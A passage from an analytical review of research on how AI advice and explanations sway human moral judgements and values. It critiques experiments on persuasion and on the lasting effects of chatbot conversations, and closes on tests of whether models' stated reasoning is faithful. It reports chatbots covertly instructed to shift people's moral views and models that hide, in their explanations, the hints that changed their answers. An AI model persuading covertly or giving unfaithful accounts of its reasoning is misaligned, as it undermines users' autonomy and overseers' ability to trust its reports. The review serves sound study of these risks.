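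The paper is also unclear about which moral view the AI's scripted answers supported. It first describes them as deontological, meaning based on duties and prohibitions. It later describes the culture of the Russian participants as mainly deontological, and concludes that the AI's reasons moved people towards the opposite, utilitarian view, which favours saving the most lives. The answer format is inconsistent too. The description of the method has a choice between two options, while the questionnaire has a five-point scale.

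The original answers would clear all this up. Until someone reanalyses them, the 0.80 is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

### How both results could be true

If Venerina and colleagues did measure conformity to the script, the two experiments could differ because bare advice had more influence in one than in the other. In the trolley experiment, a single sentence from ChatGPT produced a gap of 54 points, which left less room for an argument to increase it. The synthetic voice apparently had little influence until it gave reasons. This wouldn't explain why bare advice was powerful in one experiment and weak in the other.

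The oddness of the answers can't be the whole explanation. Pushing the stranger is the unpopular answer to the trolley problem, yet 77% of people endorsed it after ChatGPT recommended it without giving reasons.

The number of dilemmas is a more likely explanation. A person who receives one strange verdict may doubt her own judgement, but after several she may start to doubt the adviser. One participant who heard answers without reasons wondered at first whether they had misread the question, then reread it and decided that their own answer was more moral. Reasons might prevent this loss of confidence by making the adviser seem competent. If so, participants accept the verdict partly because the adviser sounds like someone who has thought about ethics.

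Some of the AI's reasons may also have persuaded participants by their content, rather than because participants trusted the AI. One participant, who had considered one option categorically wrong, recalled the AI pointing out that everyone involved had been in the same position, which made the case seem less clear.

The format could also matter. Krügel's participants read a transcript of someone else's conversation and could skim the argument, while Venerina's had to listen to each justification before answering. The experiments took place years apart in different countries, and Krügel's used arguments from a 2022 chatbot rather than ones researchers had prepared, as Venerina's did. A better argument might have made ChatGPT's advice more persuasive.

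Two studies seem to me too few to separate the effects of repetition and format. Repetition gives the clearest prediction, which is that as strange verdicts accumulate, bare advice should lose more of its influence than advice with reasons.

### Reasons in professional judgement

A field experiment outside moral philosophy gives some support to the view that reasons matter. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 228 people, 72 of them experts, who screened 48 proposals for a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurship. Some screeners worked without AI, some received pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, and some received such recommendations with a written rationale.

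Screeners who had AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, they followed GPT-4's advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. On objective criteria, which facts can settle, they followed the advice about equally often with or without a rationale. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

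A fluent paragraph may likewise sway the woman more about how much each consideration matters to her than about fall statistics, because she can check the statistics. The parallel is imperfect because the screeners were applying an organisation's criteria, not deciding how to live. They could follow a rationale about someone else's proposal without revising their own values.

The result also fits the idea that people follow moral advice to relieve the distress of deciding. Screening a proposal is tedious but rarely agonising, so a verdict without reasons offers less relief than it does in a trolley dilemma, and giving reasons can add more to the advice's influence.

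Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were given a rationale. Close reading may have helped them spot weak reasons, or people who already disagreed may have clicked more while looking for support.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later analysis that compared the screeners' decisions in the experiment with those of an independent expert panel. Recommendations without reasons improved the decisions. Adding a narrative made screeners more compliant but did not improve their decisions, mainly because they accepted more of the AI's mistaken advice to reject. The researchers conclude that screeners relied on the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. Advice counted as mistaken if the panel disagreed with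 it, and on subjective criteria the panel's view is itself a judgement, though presumably a well-informed one.

### Whether people read the reasons at all

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study trust in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found that participants often barely looked at the explanations, which could hardly have persuaded people who hadn't read them. The 283 people in the analysis predicted whether university students would drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Depending on their group, they saw either no explanation or the same information presented as highlighted data, a bar chart or a written text.

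The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and its explanation.

Yet the written explanations seemed to change participants' minds. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. (The odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching.) Highlighting had no significant effect.

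The evidence doesn't establish that explanations persuade people who don't read them. In every case with the hidden instruction, the AI agreed with the participants' first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Participants spent almost twice as long on suggestions that contradicted them, and only those could change their minds. The woman wants to stay at home and the system recommends that she move, so she is in the situation where participants looked longest.

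The comparison between formats also has a problem, because Spillner and colleagues changed the AI between rounds. They tested the highlighting and the version without explanations first, using scripted suggestions, and tested the text and the bar chart later, using a real model that they had deliberately limited. Some of the apparent effect of the text could come from that change. The estimate of that effect is also very uncertain, with a plausible range from about 2 to 22 times the odds.

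Among people without experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). People with AI experience were more discerning, switching 36.9% of the time when the AI was wrong and 51.1% when it was right.

Some people avoid explanations on purpose. Rand's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026) describes how people in the Harvard loan experiment skipped explanations most often when their bonuses depended on repayment. Those explanations could have revealed whether race or gender had affected a borrower's risk score. So people may sometimes skip an explanation because they suspect it would make convenient advice harder to follow, rather than out of laziness.

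Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that people may accept fewer wrong recommendations when checking an explanation takes less effort or benefits them more. The woman has more at stake than a paid volunteer, so she might read every line. But she might also be exhausted and want someone to decide for her.

### Persuasive wording and the presence of text

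If the content of an explanation matters, a more persuasive version should have more effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 320 people, who predicted either whether someone's income exceeded a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o. One group saw only these, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations appeared word by word to encourage people to read them, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

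Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often than predictions alone did. The persuasive style had a similar but only marginally significant effect, and the extreme style produced no further increase. Its exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. None of the styles made decisions more accurate.

A follow-up analysis suggests why. People who saw only predictions followed correct ones noticeably more often than incorrect ones. People who also saw explanations followed both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for incorrect predictions. So the explanations increased reliance without helping people tell good predictions from bad. Marusich and colleagues didn't plan this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation. They also checked whether newer models write very different explanations and, based on the texts, don't expect a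 substantially different outcome.

A similar warning comes from a study of primary care physicians and laypeople, in which adding explanations to an AI's recommendation seemed to do more harm than good in some situations (reported in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026).

Perhaps any text would have this effect. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this with a placebo, an explanation without real content, and reports that the gain in confidence came from the presence of text, not its content. But the judges were language models standing in for people, so the result is only a reason to run the same test on humans.

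Although the woman's weights have no right answers, as these prediction tasks do, the tasks suggest a test that applies to both. Someone who assesses reasons should respond more to good ones than to bad or empty ones. If an empty paragraph changes her weights as much as a strong argument does, she may feel persuaded, but she didn't exercise the judgement that epistemic autonomy requires.

### An experiment that could settle it

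No published experiment has compared advice alone, empty text and real arguments on the same moral dilemmas. Such an experiment could distinguish three explanations of the existing results.

| What people receive | If only the verdict matters | If any explanation helps | If the content matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | full effect | smaller effect | smaller effect |
| Verdict and empty text | full effect | full effect | smaller effect |
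| Verdict and weak argument | full effect | full effect | slightly larger effect |
| Verdict and strong argument | full effect | full effect | full effect |
| Strong argument, no verdict | little effect | little effect | clear effect |

Independent readers would have to rate the arguments' strength beforehand, so that "strong" didn't just mean "persuasive in this experiment". The last row is the hardest to get right because an argument for only one side implies a verdict.

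In each row, equal numbers of participants should receive advice for and against an option, and a further group should receive no advice. This would measure the same gap that Krügel's team did and also show how far each recommendation moved people. Everyone should face a series of dilemmas in random order. The first would repeat the trolley experiment's single encounter, and the later ones would show whether advice without reasons loses its influence as people see more strange verdicts. Having some people read the advice and others hear it would test the effect of format.

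The study would need roughly 2,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that arguments widen the gap by 10 points on a single dilemma. They would be split into four groups of about 600, given advice for or against, with or without an argument. That is nearly four times as many people as Krügel and colleagues had for ChatGPT, and testing the empty texts and weak arguments would require more.

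To test whether the advice changed participants' values, the researchers should also measure how much weight participants give each value before and after the advice, then pose a new case without an adviser. Participants who took the advice only to resolve the dilemma should answer the new case as they would have before. Those who accepted the argument should apply it to the new case, even if advice without reasons would have led them to the same answer in the original dilemma.

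## How long the changes last and how often they arise in ordinary use

If talking to an AI system has changed a person's values, the change should still be there when she answers questions about them on her own weeks later. Two experiments from 2026 tested this by having people discuss moral questions with a chatbot and questioning them again two weeks later. Both report lasting changes, and the evidence from one is fairly good. But in both, the researchers had told the chatbot which way to push people's views, so the results can't show how often ordinary use changes anyone's values. The best evidence on that so far comes from an experiment with AI-written history and an analysis of about 1.5 million real conversations.

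### A chatbot for duties and a chatbot for consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. They instructed one to reason from duties, so that it treated some acts as wrong however much good they do. They instructed the other to reason from consequences, so that it favoured whatever leaves people best off overall. The 124 participants took part three times:

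- In the first session, they judged 20 moral dilemmas alone.
- A week later, they discussed the same 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and gave a judgement after each discussion.
- Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

The discussions were live but short, averaging about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. The analysis excludes 34 of the 160 people who signed up because they did not finish all three sessions.

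### Measuring two moral tendencies separately

Someone who refuses to push a stranger in front of a trolley may care a lot about not killing, or may care little about the five people on the track. A single score doesn't show which. The woman's value weights have the same limitation, because lowering the weight on independence automatically raises the weight on safety.

Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method that *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* traces back to memory research. The method presents each dilemma in two versions. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* gives the example of townspeople hiding from soldiers while a baby is about to cry. In the incongruent version, the soldiers will murder everyone unless someone smothers the baby, so duty and consequences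 conflict. In the congruent version, the soldiers will only force the townspeople into hard labour, so killing the baby is supposed to be wrong by both standards.

The method assumes that concern for consequences decides a person's answer with probability *U*. When it doesn't, a sense of duty decides the answer with probability *D*, and when neither does, the person accepts the harm. In congruent dilemmas, both tendencies lead to rejection. In incongruent ones, only duty does:

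- P(reject, congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*
- P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − *U*)*D*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *U*, and dividing the second line by 1 − *U* leaves *D*. This gives the formulas that Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020) examine in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*:

- *U* = P(reject, congruent) − P(reject, incongruent)
- *D* = P(reject, incongruent) / (1 − *U*)

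Here are three invented sets of answers.

| Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | *U* (consequences) | *D* (duty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

A person who moves from the top row to the middle row has become more willing to cause harm to prevent something much worse, and nearly all of the change appears in *U*. A person who moves from the top row to the bottom row rejects harm more often in both kinds of dilemma, and only *D* changes. For comparison, participants in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* rejected harm in an average of 84.1% of congruent dilemmas and 51.2% of incongruent ones, which gives a *U* of about 0.33 and a *D* of about 0.76.

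The method is crude for individuals because, with ten dilemmas of each kind, one different answer changes *U* by 0.1. Kunnari and colleagues tested the scores on 1,010 people and found them too unreliable to rank one person against another, though they note that averaging over a group can cancel much of the error. Lyu's team compared group averages, so this problem matters less for their results.

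A bigger problem is that participants may not see the dilemmas as the researchers do. In the foreign-language study, 78.5% of participants approved of an abortion in the version that both moral views were supposed to condemn. And anyone who says no to everything gets a perfect score for duty. Kunnari and colleagues mention a later version of the method that adds a third score for a general preference for inaction, but Lyu's team used the original.

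### What was left after two weeks

The published averages are on a standardised scale, on which 0 is the average over all three sessions and 1 is one standard deviation.

| Score and group | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty score, duty chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty score, consequences chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences score, duty chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
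| Consequences score, consequences chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for the principle it argued from, and neither significantly changed the other score. Two weeks later, 72% of the rise in the duty score and 81% of the rise in the consequences score remained.

These percentages are a little high, because scores can drift on their own and this experiment had no group without a chatbot. Comparing the two chatbot groups is safer, since participants were assigned to them at random. Straight after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on duty and 0.98 on consequences. After two weeks, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 70% of the people who had talked to the duty chatbot would still have had a higher duty score than the average person in the other group, and the equivalent figure for consequences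 would be about 77%. These differences are substantial for a single session, but the gap in duty scores had shrunk by about two fifths, which is hard to reconcile with the "slight decay" described in the paper's abstract.

Lyu and colleagues also conclude that an increased concern for consequences lasts better than an increased sense of duty, because only the duty score fell significantly in the last two weeks. The two scores fell by 0.23 and 0.16. When two falls are this similar, one can easily be significant and the other not by chance, so the conclusion needs a direct test of the difference between them.

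The third and final session is the most informative because participants answered alone. In the second, they answered right after hearing the chatbot's view of each dilemma, so they may only have been taking its advice. But in the third session they were also answering the same 20 dilemmas for the third time, and some may have remembered their answers and wanted to be consistent. Lyu and colleagues argue that two weeks is long enough to limit this. That is probably true for individual answers, but a participant who remembered just one rule, such as "save the most people", could reproduce most of them. If she still accepted the rule, her values may well have changed, but not if she was only repeating herself. New dilemmas would have helped to distinguish these cases.

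### From dilemmas to policies

A second experiment tested whether the effect carries over to new questions. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to the duty chatbot, the consequences chatbot or no chatbot. After the dilemmas, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each of 11 policies and how willing they were to vote for it. Their local government was supposedly considering the policies, and the chatbots had not discussed any of them.

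Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who talked to the duty chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on duty and 0.75 lower on consequences. The consequences chatbot raised the consequences score by 0.67 and left the duty score about the same.

The researchers estimate that the duty chatbot's effect on duty scores reduced agreement with 10 of the 11 policies, and willingness to vote for all 11, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points. The policies included abortion rights and gun restrictions, but also the death penalty and torture of terrorists, so participants did not simply move to the left or right. The consequences chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

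Lyu and colleagues had predicted this. People who focus on duty worry about doing wrong, and supporting a new law feels more like doing something than leaving the old one in place. People who focus on consequences disagree about what those will be, so they have no reason to move in the same direction.

The explanation is plausible, but the figures are indirect effects, calculated by multiplying two estimates. For abortion rights, the duty chatbot raised the duty score by 0.63. The reported effect on agreement is −0.52, which implies that each extra point on the duty score went with about 0.83 points less support. Participants were randomly assigned to the duty chatbot, but the link between duty scores and views on abortion is only a correlation. Kunnari and colleagues note that religious people tend to have higher duty scores, and religion could explain that link. If it does, raising someone's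 duty score with a chatbot might not reduce their support for abortion rights. A difference in policy support between the randomly assigned groups would be better evidence.

Another difficulty is that every policy was new. The duty chatbot may have made people more reluctant to act in general, and the original version of process dissociation can't distinguish that from a stronger sense of duty. In the care example, a general reluctance to act would favour staying at home, even if the woman weighed independence and safety as before.

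The policy questions also came in the same session as the chatbot. Lyu's team therefore found that changes can last on old questions, and found some evidence that they carry over to new ones, but did not test whether changes on new questions last.

### Five-minute conversations about everyday wrongs

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used milder cases, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. In a laboratory in Hong Kong, 53 people rated eight such cases from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. The chatbot tried to change their rating for four cases and chatted about something neutral, such as whether dogs are better than cats, for the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of the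 participants rated all eight cases again.

If the participant's first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, citing considerations such as the person's motives or the pressure they were under. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness, citing considerations such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was chosen at random. The chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing.

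| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes appeared to last and grow slightly, but the study's design makes it hard to tell how much of the later change came from the chatbot.

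The problem is regression to the mean. An unusually high rating partly reflects mood or attention at the time, so the person's next rating of the same case will tend to be lower. Unusually low ratings will tend to rise for the same reason. Someone who usually gives the manager a 6 might give him a 7 on the day of the experiment and go back to 6 two weeks later without any persuasion. Since the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, regression looks just like persuasion. Pooling the neutral conversations doesn't correct for this, because their high ratings fall, their low ratings rise, and the changes cancel out.

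Teng and colleagues recognised the problem and analysed the high and low ratings from the neutral conversations separately. Neither set had changed significantly straight after the conversation, but the ratings the chatbot argued about had, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings from neutral conversations fell significantly without any persuasion, while the ratings the chatbot had argued down stayed about the same.

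This contrast suggests that the chatbot's effect weakened, although the researchers take it as evidence that the persuasion lasted. If the chatbot lowered some ratings and the untouched ones then fell towards them, the difference it had made was shrinking. Some of that difference may have survived, but finding out would mean comparing the total change over the two weeks for matching high and low ratings. The researchers report only the change during the session and the change afterwards.

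### Whether the effect grew

Teng and colleagues say that the effect strengthened over the two weeks. They found no significant difference between ratings straight after the conversation and at follow-up, so the claim is based on effect sizes. For stricter judgements, the reported Cohen's *d* rises from 1.576 to 2.269.

In a before-and-after comparison, *d* is usually the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The reported figures seem to be the standard deviations themselves, because only that reading fits the published averages and p-values. Doing the division gives different results:

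| Chatbot's direction | Average change, straight after | *d* | Average change, two weeks later | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 1.25 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 0.65 |
| More lenient | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Both rows cover the 26 people who had conversations in both directions, so the changes towards leniency differ slightly from those in the larger group. The average change grew a little, but the changes varied more from person to person, and the effect got slightly weaker relative to that variation.

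The overall measure, which combines both directions, has a similar error. The paper reports *d* = 0.181 right after the conversation, but with 51 people, its test result of *t*(50) = 3.514 implies a *d* of 3.514/√51, or about 0.49. At follow-up, the paper reports 0.413, but the test result implies about 0.31. The published effect size therefore more than doubles over time, while the actual effect seems to have fallen by about a third.

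Regression to the mean can also distort this measure. In conversations about the case, any movement in the chatbot's direction counts as persuasion, whether the rating goes up or down, but in the neutral conversations, rises and falls offset each other.

### Awareness, punishment and reasons

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence, but a participant could easily notice that the chatbot was trying to change her mind and still like it or find it just as convincing. The researchers could have asked participants directly what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

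Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. If their moral standards had changed, one might expect these ratings to change too. The overall effect on punishment was small straight after the conversation and had disappeared two weeks later, although participants whom the chatbot had urged to be stricter did want more punishment at follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot targeted immorality ratings and that punishment is a separate judgement. Both points are fair, but they make it more likely that participants had changed their view of particular cases than that they had adopted a new general standard.

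The paper suggests that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, since an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. But hearing arguments in a five-minute conversation is very different from learning what other people think. A fair comparison would have a person present the same arguments in the same five minutes.

Neither experiment included a group that received only verdicts, without reasons, so we can't tell how much of the change depended on the reasons. Teng's chatbot came closer to offering reasons alone, because it was instructed to raise considerations and never to ask for a new rating.

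### Accurate summaries that nobody asked to persuade

Outside the laboratory, few people talk to a chatbot that has been secretly instructed to change their morals, but the way a chatbot presents facts may still influence people who ask it for information. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,912 people. Everyone read about two events in American history, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

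| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All the summaries were factually accurate. For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o only to write as a historian and teacher, yet it moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal version.

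The effect is small. If opinions followed a bell curve, about 56% of people who read the default summary would be more liberal than the average Wikipedia reader, compared with 50% if the summary made no difference. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summary had no significant effect on any group. Because Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, the experiment shows that the two sources influence readers differently, but not which one is slanted. The researchers asked for opinions immediately, so they can't say whether the difference lasted even a day.

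Still, it is the closest of these experiments to everyday use, because the default summary was not meant to persuade anyone. Like a feature-based chart, a summary can change what people think is important just by what it emphasises.

### Whether small effects add up

The sociologist Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects modest in AlphaGalileo's press release *AI's hidden bias*, but says they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives some support for this idea, as it found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. But it mostly tested judgements about what people saw or how they read others, so its results may not be a good guide to values.

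Whether small effects accumulate depends on how much of each effect fades between exposures. Suppose each conversation the woman has about her care lowers the weight she puts on independence by 0.02, and 72% of any change remains after two weeks, as in Lyu's results for duty. She starts at 0.6 and will choose residential care if that weight falls below about 0.45.

If she has one conversation every two weeks, the total change levels off at 0.02/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.07. Her weight settles near 0.53 and she stays at home, however many years this goes on. If she talks to the system every day, much less of the change fades between conversations, and she crosses the threshold after eight of them. This assumes that every conversation has the same effect, though people probably get used to an argument they have heard before. Even so, the same explanations could affect her very differently coming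 from a daily companion than from a fortnightly adviser.

### How often people hand over moral judgements

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations and summarise common patterns, so that people did not need to read them.

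They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine a user's autonomy. It could distort her beliefs about reality, distort her value judgements, or lead her to act against her values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, they measured the potential for each of these rather than the thing itself. For value judgements, this potential arises when a user delegates moral questions to the AI. The classification had four levels:

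| Level | Typical conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks what the AI thinks, but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks the AI to judge, and it becomes the arbiter of right and wrong |
| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to the AI |

Severe cases were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues use the example of a service with 100 million conversations a day, which would still have 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily at that rate. They also examined 7,883 moderate or severe cases. If those were all the cases in the sample, the combined rate was about one in 190.

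Rates differed greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems. The rate was about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. These rates combine the three problems, so they don't show how often people delegated value judgements in each area. But they suggest that an average over all conversations understates the risk for someone like the woman, who is asking about her health and how to live.

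In the typical case, users asked the AI to judge someone they knew, their own behaviour or whether a relationship could work. The AI called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do, and users rarely pushed back. Sharma and colleagues say almost all of these users actively sought the AI's moral view. In Teng's experiment, by contrast, the chatbot started the persuasion and hid it.

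A person can ask for a verdict without their values changing. The researchers also looked for evidence that users had made judgements that conflicted with their own values, and found none in the December sample. They warn against reading much into this, because they could detect such a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. The method is least able to detect the changes that matter here, because a person who has fully adopted a new value has nothing to regret.

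### What users think of these conversations

Users seemed to like conversations in which they handed over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements had a higher share of positive ratings than average, which could be a problem if a company trains its models on user approval. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had made a judgement she later disowned, so people may like a verdict at first but dislike it after seeing its consequences.

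In the same data, all three problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. Newer models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings.

### Limits of letting a model classify the conversations

Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to filter out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one to classify the rest. The filter kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept, so the totals miss some cases. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level disagreement can change whether a conversation is counted. For example, the main figures would include a conversation that the model rates moderate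 even if a human would rate it mild and leave it out.

Errors also matter more when the cases being counted are rare. If the models wrongly flagged two in every 1,000 harmless conversations, they would produce about 3,000 false cases, compared with the 7,883 cases that the researchers examined. The paper warns that its figures are not a definitive count. They also come from one company's chatbot, and other systems attract different users and answer them differently.

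Even a perfect classifier would miss much of the influence found in the experiments, because it would count delegation rather than changes in values. Suppose the woman asks only for facts about the two kinds of care, and the system adds that safety should come first at her age. She finds this sensible, never asks for a moral opinion, and gives independence less weight from then on. That conversation would probably count as mild at most. If she instead repeatedly asks whether it is selfish to want to stay at home, is told each time that it is, and ignores the answer, the conversation could count as moderate or severe even though her values haven't changed.

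## Why a system may explain persuasively rather than truthfully

In the experiments on lasting change, the chatbots pushed people in a particular direction because researchers had told them to. A system can also explain persuasively without such instructions. Its explanation may have little to do with what produced its recommendation, so nothing ensures that the explanation is true. And if its developers train it on people's approval, they may reward it for being convincing even when it is wrong.

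### Testing an explanation for faithfulness

Researchers can't simply see what produced a language model's answer, so they test the faithfulness of its explanation indirectly. They change something in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the change. For example, someone could ask the care-planning system for a recommendation twice, adding the second time that the woman's doctor favours a move. If the recommendation switches to residential care but the explanation mentions only falls, it has left out the doctor's view, which changed the answer.

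*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and found that these swayed the models' answers without appearing in their step-by-step reasoning. Young also describes a 2025 Anthropic study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

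Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning included an acknowledgment that the answer depended on the hint. The reasoning included one in 69.7% of these cases overall, but the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the difference.

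| What the hint told the model | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The sixth hint rearranged the answer options and rarely changed the answer, so Young left it out of this comparison.

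People seldom give a chatbot a stolen answer key, but they often tell it what an expert thinks or refer to something it said earlier. So the woman would be most likely to introduce the influences that the models acknowledged least.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young also used a looser method, which accepted any recognisable mention of the hint and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. With this method, the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often gave something else as the basis for their answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, compared with 39% in Anthropic's, a difference Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The higher figures from 2026 are therefore not good evidence that models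 have become more faithful.

### Reasoning that the user doesn't see

Those tests examined the models' reasoning, but a user may read only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) therefore took 10,506 cases in which a model had given the hinted wrong answer, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
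|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, used such words in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning and answers differed much less often.

The 55.4% may be too high. Young's search terms included everyday words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which could easily appear by chance in long reasoning but not in a short answer. But the care-planning system could also refer to the doctor's opinion throughout its reasoning and then give the woman two sentences about falls. She would have no way to discover this, though an auditor with access to the reasoning could.

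### What an omission proves

Every explanation leaves something out, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts explanations as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. They ran other tests on reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots, and in another, they made the model unlearn a single step of it. If the model's answer changed, the reasoning had mattered to the answer. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that had failed the hint test passed one of these other tests.

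They also had the models write many explanations for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance with 16 explanations was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. For other kinds of hint, extra explanations made little difference.

This supports their claim that a missing hint doesn't prove the rest of the explanation is false. It is less reassuring for a user, who normally reads only one explanation. If each attempt had only a one-in-seven chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would still produce at least one mention about 92% of the time. An incomplete explanation can also mislead her as badly as a false one. If the system made its recommendation partly because its owner has empty rooms to fill, a true account of its other reasons would leave out the fact she most needs.

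A different test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the system will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about health, business and ethics. Five other models then predicted how each would answer a slightly different question, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

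gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

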